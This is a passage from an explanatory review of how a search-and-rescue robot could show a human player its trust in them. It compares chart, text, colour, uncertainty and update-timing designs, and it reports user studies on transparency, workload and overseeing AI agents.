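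Each design can hide what the other shows. If a player searches rooms reliably but never turns up for rescues, both search beliefs could be 0.8, both rescue beliefs -0.8, and the obstacle beliefs 0. Dumitrescu's line would then be at 0, as it is for someone who has just started, while Uleia's chart would show one green, one orange and one red bar. For a player with 0.6 for competence and 0.1 for willingness on every task, Uleia's bars would all be green, and only Dumitrescu's bars would show the gap between competence and willingness.

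| What the player may ask | Three bars | Line with bars |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks does the robot trust me with? | Roughly | No |
| Is its trust rising or falling? | Only from memory | Yes |
| Which is lower, competence or willingness? | No | Yes, averaged over tasks |
| How settled are the estimates? | No | Yes, averaged over tasks |
| Why did the estimate change? | No | Yes, on hovering |
| Will the robot rely on me for the next job? | Not reliably | Not reliably |

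In the rescue game, the robot decides task by task, so a single line for overall trust is of little use to a player. If the line falls, the player can't tell whether to answer more rescue requests or to announce their searches. A line over time makes more sense for a long warehouse shift, where a slow decline is easy to miss. Three small lines, one per task, would show both the task and the trend, if the player has time to look at them.

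The percentages in Dumitrescu's bars can also mislead. If the display maps -1 to 0 percent and 1 to 100 percent, a willingness belief of 0.2 becomes 60 percent. A player could read that as a 60 percent chance of coming when called, but the model contains no such probability. A belief confidence of 60 percent would produce a bar with the same height and unit, but it is the probability that this robot will consult its beliefs at the next decision.

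### Numbers and words

People interpret a percentage in more ways than designers expect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about confidence indicators. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between these interpretations during a single interview.

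The same researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85 or 30), source icons alone, source icons with cautious or confident wording, or nothing extra. People rated their trust before and after learning whether the answer was right.

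Before people learned whether an answer was right, they gave the highest trust ratings to answers with labels and the lowest to answers with percentages. The difference was only 0.13 standard deviations, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no indicator. After they learned, the indicators made no significant difference to trust, but trust in right and wrong answers differed by almost two standard deviations.

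These results don't show that labels work better than percentages. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so no indicator could help anyone spot a wrong answer. People also judged a still image instead of working with the system. The interviews are more useful for a trust display. A bare "60%" next to a player's name could be read as a forecast, a grade or the share of requests they have answered. "Chance that you will come when you agree to help: 60%" is much harder to misread.

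Even a clearly labeled number can look more exact than the evidence behind it. For a player who came to three of four rescues, the counting method gives an estimate of 67 percent with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so the second digit means nothing. "About two in three, from four requests" contains all the useful information and shows how little evidence there is.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) uses probes to read a chatbot's internal representation of its user, for example whether the model treats the user as an older adult. A formula converts the probe's result to a number between 0 and 1. On a screen, a number like that looks like a probability, even if nobody has compared it with outcomes.

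Older research gives mixed advice. In their 2014 review, Chen and colleagues concluded that numerical probabilities confuse people and suggested ranges or graphics instead, but acknowledged that the literature was far from clear. In one experiment they cite, people betting on basketball games made worse choices with probabilities than with verbal cues. In another, on automated air traffic control, a graphic of the likely spread in speed and heading helped more than a single probability from the system. Adding projected flight paths to that graphic did not significantly improve accuracy.

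Words are a serious alternative to a chart, although people differ widely in what they understand by a phrase like "very confident". *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots* (Pietroianu, 2024) compared the two in another simulation from Delft. A robot searched a burning office building and calculated how morally sensitive each situation was from facts such as the temperature, the spread of smoke and the number of victims. Twenty people saw this calculation as a bar chart, and another twenty read the same information as text.

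The text group reported more trust in the robot's abilities than the chart group, averaging 5.89 against 5.37 on a scale up to 7, and slightly more satisfaction with the explanations. They also overruled the robot's choice of who should decide a little more often, 1.10 times per person against 0.80. But Pietroianu reports no significance tests for these outcomes, and the groups already differed. Thirteen of the twenty people in the text group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with one in the chart group, and the text group was more inclined to trust technology in general. For trust in the robot's morals, the text group averaged higher, but the medians were almost equal.

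The study is therefore weak evidence for text, but it is a reason to doubt that a chart is automatically better. Both Delft display designers had some grounds to assume that it was. Dumitrescu relied on a 2021 study in which people preferred visual explanations to text, though adding text to the visual version improved performance. Uleia's labels and Dumitrescu's hover texts both add text to visuals. Two of Dumitrescu's players wanted the explanations in the chat instead, which suggests that words work better where people are already reading.

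### Bars, dots, icons and faces

Bars are among the best marks for comparing a few values, because they all start from the same line. *Neural Transparency* (2025) instead uses a sunburst, a ring of segments that extend further outwards for stronger traits, in a tool that predicts a chatbot's personality from its internal activations. Its designers chose this form because the traits fall into positive, negative and neutral groups, which a ring can keep together. A sunburst could also group RescueBot's six beliefs by task. But segments that point in different directions are harder to compare than side-by-side bars, and someone looking for victims has less time to study a diagram than someone designing a chatbot.

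A *quantile dot plot* lets people read probabilities from a forecast by counting dots. It divides the prediction into equally likely outcomes and draws each one as a dot. Suppose the robot predicts how long it will need to clear a tree, and the display shows this as twenty dots along a time axis. Each dot stands for a 5 percent chance, so if the player has 40 seconds left and fourteen dots lie before the 40-second mark, the predicted chance of success is 70 percent. The player can check a different deadline by counting again, which isn't possible with a single printed percentage.

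*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) lists quantile dot plots among the effective ways to show numerical uncertainty, though counting the dots takes a moment. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the player will come, has no spread of outcomes to draw, so the equivalent is a row of ten figures with, say, seven filled in. Such frequencies don't prevent every error. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which they improved people's reasoning about probabilities and another in which the usual illusions persisted.

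Frequencies are most useful near the ends of the scale. A rise from 95 to 99 percent looks slight as a bar or a number, but a display of a hundred dots shows the failures dropping from five to one. A player deciding whether to leave a critically injured victim to the robot should notice that difference.

Icons can show more information in less space, but they can also be hard to read. Chen and colleagues describe a design called DICON, which uses panels, colours and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about trust in one symbol. They think people are likely to find that there are too many combinations to remember, and that two symbols can look nearly identical when one important value differs. A trust display that combined competence, willingness, confidence and task in one icon would have the same problems.

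A smiling or frowning face is easier to learn but a poor fit, because it suggests a feeling that the software doesn't have. A player who sees a frown may conclude that the robot is annoyed with them when it has only recorded two missed requests. A designer also can't draw a threshold on a frown, so the player can't tell how much sadder the face has to get before the robot stops asking for help.

### Colour

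Uleia's green, orange and red follow a familiar scheme, which has a drawback because people associate these colours with danger. Fygenson and colleagues used red, yellow and green to show how confident forecasters were, and people associated the colours with danger much more strongly than they did blur or transparency. This suits a warning that a bridge may collapse, but a red bar in a trust display means only that the robot has seen some missed requests or false reports. It may alarm or offend the player more than the evidence justifies.

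These colours also clash with the rescue game's map, where critically injured victims are red, mildly injured ones are yellow and trees are green. A player who has learned to hurry towards red has to learn that it means something else in the chart. Shades of a colour that the map doesn't use would avoid the clash.

People with red-green colour blindness may not be able to tell Uleia's green bars from the red ones, but they can still read the chart because each bar's direction from the line at 0 and the label on top show the same information. Fygenson and colleagues also gave their three colours different lightness, so that the order is still visible in greyscale. This is a sensible precaution, and printing the screen in black and white is an easy way to check it. Only eleven people in the two experiments with colours reported being colour-blind, which is too few to show how well the difference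 in lightness helps.

### Telling a low estimate from an unsure one

A bar near 0 in Uleia's chart can mean that the robot has seen nothing yet, that the player's good and bad actions have cancelled out, or that high competence is offsetting low willingness. Separate bars for competence and willingness solve the third problem. To distinguish the first two cases, the display also has to show how certain the estimate is.

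Fygenson and colleagues tested ways of doing this in three experiments with 923 people. Participants acted as operators of an electrical circuit in an area with high fire danger. They saw a chart of recent wind speed with a shaded band for the forecast, and chose whether to shut off the power in case the wind exceeded 50 miles per hour. A right decision earned 5 cents, each shut-off cost 2 cents, and leaving the power on when the wind exceeded that speed cost 10 cents. With these payments, shutting off the power earns more on average when the chance of exceeding 50 miles per hour is above 35 percent.

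In the first experiment, some charts had a caption that gave the forecasters' confidence as low or high, and others had no caption. The "low" caption moved people's decisions towards the middle. It raised the odds of a shut-off by about 80 percent when the chance of crossing was 25 percent, but cut them by about a quarter when the chance was 50 percent and by about 40 percent when it was 75 percent. The "high" caption made little difference except when the chance was 95 percent.

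The other two experiments added a medium confidence level and tested drawings, with about 78 people for each version. One added small icons to the caption, varying their blur, transparency or colour. The other replaced the caption with changes to the forecast band itself. Most of the drawings affected decisions much as text did. With transparent icons or a dark "fog" around the band, though, the gap between low and high confidence was larger when the risk was small and smaller when the risk was large.

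Blur is an intuitive sign of uncertainty, but a blurred shape looks wider, so blurring the band would have changed the forecast it showed. The researchers instead drew the fog, a grey border that got darker as confidence fell. People found it less intuitive than blurred icons as a sign of uncertainty and associated it more with danger. Blurring a bar on a trust display would cause a similar problem, because the bar would have no clear top and the player couldn't see whether it reached the threshold.

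The medium level's effects didn't differ consistently from the high level's, so two levels may be enough. The experiments show only that people take such marks into account. The outcomes that set the bonuses occurred at the displayed probability, so someone who left the power on at a 75 percent risk because the forecasters sounded unsure usually lost money. A designer who marks an estimate as uncertain should expect people to act on it less decisively, and needs to be certain that this is warranted.

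Showing uncertainty can also lower trust. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026) showed 161 people maps of the United States with a circle on each state. The size of the circle showed a value, such as the rate of binge drinking. For about half the people, the circles also had fuzzier edges when the value was more uncertain. The odds of a higher trust rating were 63 percent lower for the maps with fuzzy circles.

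Trust fell further as more of the map became fuzzy, but when most states had low uncertainty, it was not significantly lower than for maps without any fuzziness. Ratings for "error-free" and "correct" fell most, while "fair" and "honest" didn't change significantly. Readers should respond to uncertain data in roughly this way, so the lower trust is not a reason to hide uncertainty.

The circles also give the value and its uncertainty separate visual features, which is a useful principle. Size shows the value and sharpness shows how good the data is, so a large, fuzzy circle is a high value that may be wrong. Bars can do the same without blur. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) includes a chart of German election polls with a hatched area extending from each bar to show the likely range. With the counting method, a player who came to three of four rescues would have a hatched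 range from about 49 to 85 percent, one standard deviation either way. After thirty of forty rescues, the range would shrink to between 67 and 81 percent. The bars would be almost the same height, but the player could see at once that the second estimate was based on more rescues.

The Delft beliefs aren't probabilities, so they have no such range. Srivastava and colleagues mention *value-suppressing palettes*, which give uncertain values less visual emphasis and could work better for these beliefs. In RescueBot's display, a bar would start as an empty outline and fill with colour as belief confidence rises. If the robot trusts by default, as most of the Delft accounts describe, the bar would also match its behaviour. The robot ignores its beliefs at zero confidence, when the bar is empty, and always consults them at full confidence, when the bar is solid.

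The outline has to stay sharp at every level so that the player can compare its height with the threshold. The legend should read "recent evidence agrees", since belief confidence in this model doesn't measure the amount of evidence. Opacity can also have only one meaning on a screen. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which more solid icons represent better-equipped vehicles, and a player who saw both uses of opacity would have to remember which meaning applied where.

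## Deciding when the display updates and how much it shows

RescueBot's beliefs can change with every message the player sends or ignores. If the display redraws each time, it distracts the player from the map, often for a change that doesn't affect what the robot does next. If it updates too rarely, the player plans around an estimate the robot has already revised. The designer has to decide when the display updates and how much it shows at once.

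### Four ways to time a display

A *continuous* display, like Dumitrescu's line, is always visible and current, but checking it takes time. A player who looks at it for one second in every ten spends one minute of a ten-minute mission on it. The player can also miss an important change because it looks much like the unimportant ones around it.

An *event-triggered* display changes only when something important happens, so it interrupts the player once per event. Depending on how the designer defines an event, the player may miss a slow decline because none of its small steps counts as one. A steady estimate also looks the same as a frozen display, but showing the time of the last update is an easy remedy.

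A display *on request*, like Dumitrescu's hover texts, takes no attention until the player asks for it. But players have to suspect that something is worth checking, and someone who believes the robot trusts them has no reason to look.

*Summaries during pauses*, which the Delft project also tried, get the player's full attention because the player has nothing else to do. But they use up mission time if the clock keeps running, and they go out of date. If the robot stops asking for help a minute after a pause, the player won't read about it until the next pause.

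One screen can combine these policies. For RescueBot, the robot's current decision for each task could stay visible in words throughout, since the text takes little space and should rarely change. The bars could update after events, the reasons could appear only when the player asks, and a longer summary could follow the mission. This arrangement is a suggestion and has not been tested.

### A trigger rule

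An event-triggered display needs an exact definition of an event. For the Delft beliefs, a workable rule is to update the screen when either of these is true:

1. The robot's decision about relying on the player for a task has changed.
2. An estimate differs by more than 0.25 from the value on the screen.

The first condition triggers an update when a small change has large consequences. If competence falls from 0 to -0.1, the bar hardly moves, but the player has dropped below the robot's threshold and will no longer get its requests. The second condition triggers an update for large changes, even those that don't cross a threshold. With the limit at 0.25, a single step of 0.4 always meets this condition, while a single step of 0.1 or 0.2 does not.

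The second condition has to compare the estimate with the value on the screen, not with the previous estimate. Suppose a player makes five small mistakes, each lowering the estimate by 0.1. A rule that compares consecutive estimates would never update the display, because no single drop exceeds 0.25, even though the total drop is 0.5. A rule that compares the estimate with the displayed value would move the bar at the third mistake, when the difference reaches 0.3.

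### Stopping the flicker

The bar can also change colour repeatedly when a score is near a threshold. With Uleia's colour limits of 0.05 and -0.05, a player at 0.10 who loses 0.2 and then earns it back sees the bar go from green to red to green within a few messages. The robot's trust score for the player is back at 0.10, but the player has seen two alarming changes and may have changed plans because of them.

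The remedy is a rule that changes the colour only when the score passes zero by a set margin. A green bar turns red only when the score falls below -0.15, and a red bar turns green only when it rises above 0.15. Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and a thermostat uses it to stop a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds. The table shows one player under both rules.

| Change | Score | Uleia's colours | Colours with a margin |
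|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | green | green |
| Loses 0.2 | -0.10 | red | green |
| Gains 0.2 | 0.10 | green | green |
| Loses 0.4 | -0.30 | red | red |
| Gains 0.2 | -0.10 | red | red |
| Gains 0.2 | 0.10 | green | red |
| Gains 0.2 | 0.30 | green | green |

The margin puts the two switching points 0.30 apart, which is more than an ordinary swing of 0.2 and less than a serious one of 0.4. The bar therefore stays green through the first dip but still turns red when the player misses a critical rescue. A designer with different step sizes can choose the margin in the same way. At the start of the mission the bar has no previous colour, so it should stay neutral until the score first passes 0.15 in either direction.

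The drawback is that the colour lags behind the score. After the missed rescue, the player needs three gains instead of two to get back to green. The dip to -0.10 is a bigger problem, because the robot may already be refusing to rely on the player while the bar is still green.

It is therefore better to build the margin into the robot's decision rule than to add it only to the display. The robot would keep relying on the player until a belief fell clearly below its threshold, and would start again only once the belief had risen clearly above it, so the colour and the behaviour would change together. If the designer can't alter the decision rule, the words giving the decision should change at once, even if they flicker, because a steady display that hides the robot's erratic behaviour is worse than a flickering one.

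Some estimates change much faster than RescueBot's. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a virtual-reality cockpit in which software flies a dogfight and the pilot can take over at any time. The helmet display shows whether the aircraft is on the offensive or the defensive, and the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Many of the software's updates arrive less than a second apart, and Taylor concludes that designers have to slow the changes to a rate pilots can perceive. Some pilots wanted to see the offensive-defensive indicator only when they were on the defensive, which would make it event-triggered. These were early findings, and Taylor gives no figures for them.

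A designer can slow the display by averaging values over the last few seconds or by holding each value on the screen for a minimum time. Both methods delay warnings as well as noise, so a forecast that the robot will fail to clear a tree in time should appear immediately if the player still has time to help.

### Whether more information overloads people

Chen and colleagues had predicted that displays showing more information would raise workload, and two of them later helped test this. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of the three transparency levels. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because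 of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with the level of transparency. Workload did not rise on either self-ratings or objective measures, and people took no longer to respond. Earlier research had found better performance but also more work and slower responses.

Most other experiments also found little extra workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, of which only two reported an increase. In one, people's eyes rested longer on each part of the display as the experimenters added symbols, which shows more processing but not necessarily more strain. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical demand, and the experimenters attributed it to the extra text people had to read. The remaining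 studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction.

The same review, however, describes an experiment in which people responded more slowly to an agent's plans when they saw more information. It also describes a series of experiments with licensed nuclear operators, in which the effect of extra information depended on what it covered and where it appeared. When displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, with further detail on dedicated screens, operators reported less workload, responded faster and noticed more deviations in the process. When two extra screens tracked an agent that was running the whole plant, workload stayed the same, but operators noticed fewer deviations and checked the system less often, perhaps because they were watching the agent's account of the plant instead of the plant itself. A workload questionnaire would not have revealed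 this problem.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes a larger test with 131 students. Each student judged 200 software recommendations about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Three-quarters of the recommendations were right. In half the missions, the screen showed only how the software weighted speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, it also showed how conditions such as terrain affected each vehicle and what each plan would achieve. With the fuller screen, students judged the recommendations more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload.

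*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also reports faster correct decisions and lower workload. It attributes this to the display's use of icons and graphics, whereas earlier studies mostly used text.

People don't always study the extra information in a fuller display closely enough to catch mistakes. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which a fuller display made people more inclined to agree with the software. They accepted good advice more often, but improved less at rejecting bad advice. In a third experiment, a fuller display made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

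People under time pressure have even less time to study the display. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared people who had 25 seconds to decide with people who had 12. The shorter limit raised workload and lowered accuracy. More transparency improved accuracy overall, but it did not offset the effects of the shorter limit. A rescue player under a ten-minute limit is closer to the 12-second group.

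Reviews disagree about whether transparency helps. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten experiments and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Tatasciore and colleagues cite other reviews that associate it with more accurate use of automation. The disagreement is understandable because "transparency" covers anything from an icon beside a valve to a paragraph of reasons. Van de Merwe and colleagues add that 12 of their 17 studies used people with no expertise in the job, and that sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

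Added information seems to burden people least when it replaces work they would otherwise have to do. In the vehicle task, people had to combine speed, fuel, visibility and terrain to check a plan, and the fuller screen did part of this for them. It also helps if the information is graphical and sits beside whatever it describes. A trust bar can easily do both, but it doesn't always replace work. It saves some guesswork for a player who needs to know whether the robot will clear the stones by itself, but only adds one more thing to look at for a player who was about to clear them anyway. These experiments tested information about the agent's plans and activities, not its opinion of the person, so they can't show how much attention people give to a low score for themselves.

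### Cues that appear only when trust looks wrong

In Okamura and Yamada's pothole experiment, the cue stayed off the screen until a person seemed to trust the drone too much. At each checkpoint, people chose between the drone's automatic inspection and looking at the road photo themselves. Automatic inspection was 90 percent accurate for the first six checkpoints. A thunderstorm then cut its accuracy to 50 percent, while people's own inspections stayed about 86 percent accurate. An indicator in the corner of the screen showed the drop to everyone.

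The system counted a choice as overtrust if the person picked automatic inspection when they would probably have done better themselves. It gave a cue only if the current choice and at least one of the two before it were overtrust. This spared people needless warnings about single lapses, but it also meant that the first mistake in the storm never triggered a cue.

One of the five groups got no cue. The others each got a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or a speech balloon that read "This choice might not be a good idea." The table shows the share of checkpoints that people inspected themselves.

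| Cue | Good weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% |

The group without a cue showed no statistically significant change in behaviour, despite the indicator, the dark sky and the thunder. Every group with a cue changed its behaviour significantly, but only the written warning produced significantly more manual inspection in the storm than no cue. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the word "choice" helped because it connected the warning to something people could do next.

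The result is good evidence for a well-worded prompt, but weaker evidence that it improves inspections. The group with the written warning was significantly better at telling potholes from clean road than the group without a cue. Its overall accuracy was also higher, at 72 percent against 60, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. Even with the warning, people used the failing automatic inspection more than a third of the time. The figures leave out 78 of the 194 people who started, because they flew the drone off the route and ran out of time. The experiment tested only overtrust, so it can't show whether a cue would persuade people to use a drone they wrongly avoided.

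A continuous display can sometimes work better than it did here. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that constantly updated information helped people calibrate their trust in earlier studies, and they suspect that their own participants needed more time to connect the indicator with the drone's mistakes.

This rule requires knowing whether the person or the agent would do the job better. In the experiment, the designers controlled the weather, so they could assume which would do better. An agent in the field would have to compare its machine self-confidence with its competence belief about the person, and an error in either would produce warnings at the wrong moments. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes another method, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which predicts how likely the person is to rely on the agent with and without a cue before deciding whether to show one.

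A mistimed cue matters because people may believe it. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) used a ten-round online search-and-rescue game. In each round, people decided whether to add the robot's finds to the team score before seeing them. One robot gained points in every round but warned after the third that it would have trouble identifying targets. The number of people who trusted it fell from 23 to 13. Another robot lost points in every round but apologized and promised to do better, and the number who trusted it rose from 10 to 18.

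Both messages pushed people towards the worse choice, but people started ignoring them after only two rounds. Perkins and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the groups were small. Still, the results suggest that designers should check the estimates behind a cue as carefully as any number on the screen, and should not repeat the cue every round.

### Alarms that state a likelihood

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, and someone has to set the threshold that triggers it. High-risk industries often set this threshold very low so that the alarm catches every critical event. Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* (2016) describes the resulting "cry wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms reduce people's trust in the system and worsen their performance. A *likelihood alarm* also indicates how probable or urgent the event is.

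Suppose a robot raises 100 alarms about blocked rescue routes, and 15 of the routes are really blocked. A player who gets the same warning each time is right to be sceptical. The robot could instead mark 80 of the alarms "possible", of which 5 are real, and 20 "likely", of which 10 are real. The player can then go straight to a "likely" blockage, which has a one in two chance of being real, and leave a "possible" one, which has a one in sixteen chance, until they pass that way. The player wastes fewer trips, even though the robot has no more information than before.

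Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which graded alarms, with steps such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", worked better than two-state alarms. They also cite experiments that found no benefit from grading. In those, people judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from software that displayed its certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1. None of these formats helped people use the software better.

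The difference may come from how people use the grade. People in the dot task had to look at every picture anyway, so a grade could only affect how much weight they gave the software's answer. An alarm's grade also helps people decide whether to leave what they are doing, as a busy rescue player must. But if only 2 of the 20 "likely" alarms were real, players would learn to ignore the word.

### People watching AI agents in 2026

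Many people now have a similar problem while they wait for an AI agent to write code or make a video. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, began with interviews of 12 people who regularly use such agents. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch its errors, but they mostly found its running record of steps unreadable. One kept missing the end of a run, even while watching for it. Nearly all the participants switched to other work during waits, then struggled to resume where they had left off.

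The researchers built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. It lists choices the agent made that the user never specified and ideas the user might want to explore, and it has its own chat for questions. In an early design, whole cards appeared while the user waited and vanished if nobody used them. These drew too much attention, so in the final version the panel stays in place and only the small text inside it changes. The panel adds suggestions as a wait goes on, removes stale ones, and offers nothing new while the user is typing to the agent.

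Sixteen people then did one task with Sidecar and one without it. Typical waits lasted a little over a minute in both cases. People spent 13 percent of the waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35 percent without it. They also rated how fragmented their attention felt on a seven-point scale, and the median was 3 with Sidecar and 6 without it. Six people found out about an unwanted decision while the agent was still working and they could stop it.

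Mental demand, however, doubled from 2.5 to 5 on the same scale. Mercado and colleagues found no such rise, probably because their display helped people with a decision they already had to make, while Sidecar gave people new decisions. Participants didn't mind thinking harder about their own task, but they got tired of working out how a suggestion related to the agent's work, especially when it concerned something several steps ahead. One person was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but new suggestions kept arriving while they were following up the last one. Many also said they looked at Sidecar more than at the agent's code. With 16 people, a single session and five mentions of novelty, the study can't show whether the benefits last.

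Sidecar's pacing would suit RescueBot. The robot could hold back minor updates while the player is carrying a victim and show them at the safe zone, where an interruption is less disruptive. An update about the next job is also more useful than one about a job the player may never reach.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) measured the burden of reviewing an agent's choices after the work is done in *Agentic Path Maps*. At the University of Washington, 48 people used an AI agent's data analyses to answer two questions, including whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Reasonable analysts could analyze either question in several ways and get very different answers. Participants saw a single analysis for one question and, for the other, a chart of three or nine analyses that marked where their choices differed.

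The researchers measured how far people moved from their first opinion towards an extreme result, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. Seeing several analyses instead of one lowered this figure by about 0.28, a large effect, but added about 138 seconds of review and raised two kinds of mental effort by 0.67 and 0.41 points on a nine-point scale. Showing nine analyses instead of three added roughly another 26 seconds, and the further drop in reliance was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The single analysis was always the highest or lowest of the set, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a more typical result.

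The study also shows why displaying information on request is risky. When the researchers asked people what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative to one of the agent's choices. The others would not have known what to ask for. But 138 seconds is nearly a quarter of a rescue mission, so this kind of comparison belongs in a review afterwards. During the mission, a player has time to consider perhaps one choice that the robot has made without asking, such as leaving area 4 until last.

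A shorter display can make people faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies of a web-browsing agent. The first study used the agent's ordinary record of its steps, which participants found long and repetitive. Ten of the twelve attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass ended with a wrong answer. In a pizza order, one person believed the record's entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the cart held only two.

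The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors considerably faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were much more confident that the agent was right. If the researchers had measured only speed, the new display would have looked like a clear success.

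## Comparing numbers alone with numbers and reasons

If a display shows only the robot's estimates, the player has to work out why the estimates changed. Adding reasons removes this guesswork but gives the player more to read. In their 2025 study of the rescue game, Centeio Jorge and colleagues tested displays with and without reasons and compared both with a robot that did not reveal its estimates.

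### Six versions of the same robot

In every version, RescueBot used the chat to announce which area it would search, report victims and ask for help. The baseline robot did nothing more. In the other five versions, each designed by a different bachelor's student, the player also learned about the robot's trust in them.

| Version | Designer | What the player saw | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time text | Sahin | A chat message when an action changed the robot's trust | In the message |
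| Real-time bars | Uleia | A coloured bar for each task | None |
| Real-time plots | Dumitrescu | A line for overall trust and three bars | On hovering |
| Text summaries | Loghin | Several pages of text while the game paused | In the text |
| Graphical summaries | Marossi | A trust graph and a short verdict while the game paused | On hovering |

The chat messages were short and direct. A player who came to help with a victim received the message "Thanks for coming over. My trust in you regarding victims increased." A player who falsely reported finding a critically injured victim received a message that began "Since you lied about finding a critical victim" and then described a significant drop in trust.

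These reasons were not always complete or correct. To avoid overloading people with text, Sahin left the adjustment for what the player would probably prefer to do out of the messages, so some changes in the willingness belief had a cause that no message mentioned. When a player agrees to help remove an obstacle but doesn't come, the robot's message gives the reason as "you did not respond to me", although the player did respond.

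The text summaries were the most thorough. Loghin listed the rooms searched and the victims rescued, each action by the player that had changed the robot's trust, and the size of each change as a percentage. The summaries also covered the player's assumed preferences, the decisions the robot had made because of its trust, and its current estimates. Increases were in green and decreases in red. The game resumed only when the player had gone through all the pages.

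Marossi's summary fit on one screen. A line showed the robot's overall trust in the player since the start, and a few sentences described how willing and competent the robot considered the player and how confident it was in that view. The summary appeared after 200 seconds or two rescues, again after 400 seconds or four rescues, and at the end.

Twenty people played each version, one mission each. All of them first completed a tutorial and heard a brief explanation of how the robot forms its trust and acts on it. The baseline players therefore knew that the robot was scoring them but never saw the score. One of Loghin's baseline players wrote, "I have no idea how the rescue bot thinks of me," and added that the information would have helped them make decisions. Some of the displays' benefit may come from ending a frustration that the introduction had created, and that people who had never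 heard of the robot's trust might not have felt.

### What changed

After the mission, players rated eight statements about their trust in the robot and seven about their satisfaction with its explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The software also logged the robot's final belief about each player's competence, on a scale from -1 to 1. The table gives the averages for the baseline and for each version that differed significantly from it.

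| Version | Natural trust | Satisfaction | Robot's competence belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.66 | 3.79 | 0.66 |
| Real-time text | 4.12 | 4.41 | 0.80 |
| Real-time bars | no significant difference | no significant difference | 0.80 |
| Real-time plots | 4.24 | 4.31 | no significant difference |
| Text summaries | 4.09 | 4.51 | no significant difference |
| Graphical summaries | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.82 |

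All four versions with reasons raised both trust and satisfaction by roughly half a point or more, a large effect compared with how much individual players differed. The bars, the only version without reasons, raised neither significantly. Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that showing the robot's estimates improves trust and satisfaction only when an explanation comes with them.

### Whether the reasons made the difference

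That conclusion is weaker because players given reasons did not rate the robot significantly higher than players given bars. The researchers compared every version with every other and found significant differences only with the baseline.

One display can raise trust significantly above the baseline while another doesn't, even if the two displays differ little from each other. With twenty people per version and this much variation in their answers, trust has to rise by about 0.3 points to differ significantly from the baseline. Suppose the bars raised it by 0.25 and the chat messages by 0.45. Only the increase from the messages would be significant, but the 0.20 difference between the two displays could easily be chance. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 100 people per version.

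The result for the bars depends on which few players are in the sample, so it can't support a rule that bars need reasons. In her thesis, Uleia compared 22 players who saw the bars with 22 baseline players and found significantly higher satisfaction with the bars (medians of 4.14 and 3.71). Trust was also slightly higher (3.87 against 3.68), but not significantly. The joint paper used 20 players per version, and the difference in satisfaction was no longer significant.

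The versions with reasons also scored higher on the satisfaction questionnaire. All seven of its statements concern explanations, for example "The RescueBot's explanations of how it works have sufficient detail." Baseline players rated these statements although the robot had explained nothing about its trust, and players with bars had seen estimates but no reasons. The scores therefore show that people noticed the explanations and found them adequate, but they give little evidence of whether people enjoyed working with the robot.

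The trust ratings avoid most of this problem, since their statements cover qualities such as the robot's reliability and predictability. But in Loghin's thesis, the answers from people who read the text summaries were poorly consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency, was 0.48 for this group, well below the customary minimum of 0.7. Loghin suspects that some players misunderstood the words "wary" and "novice".

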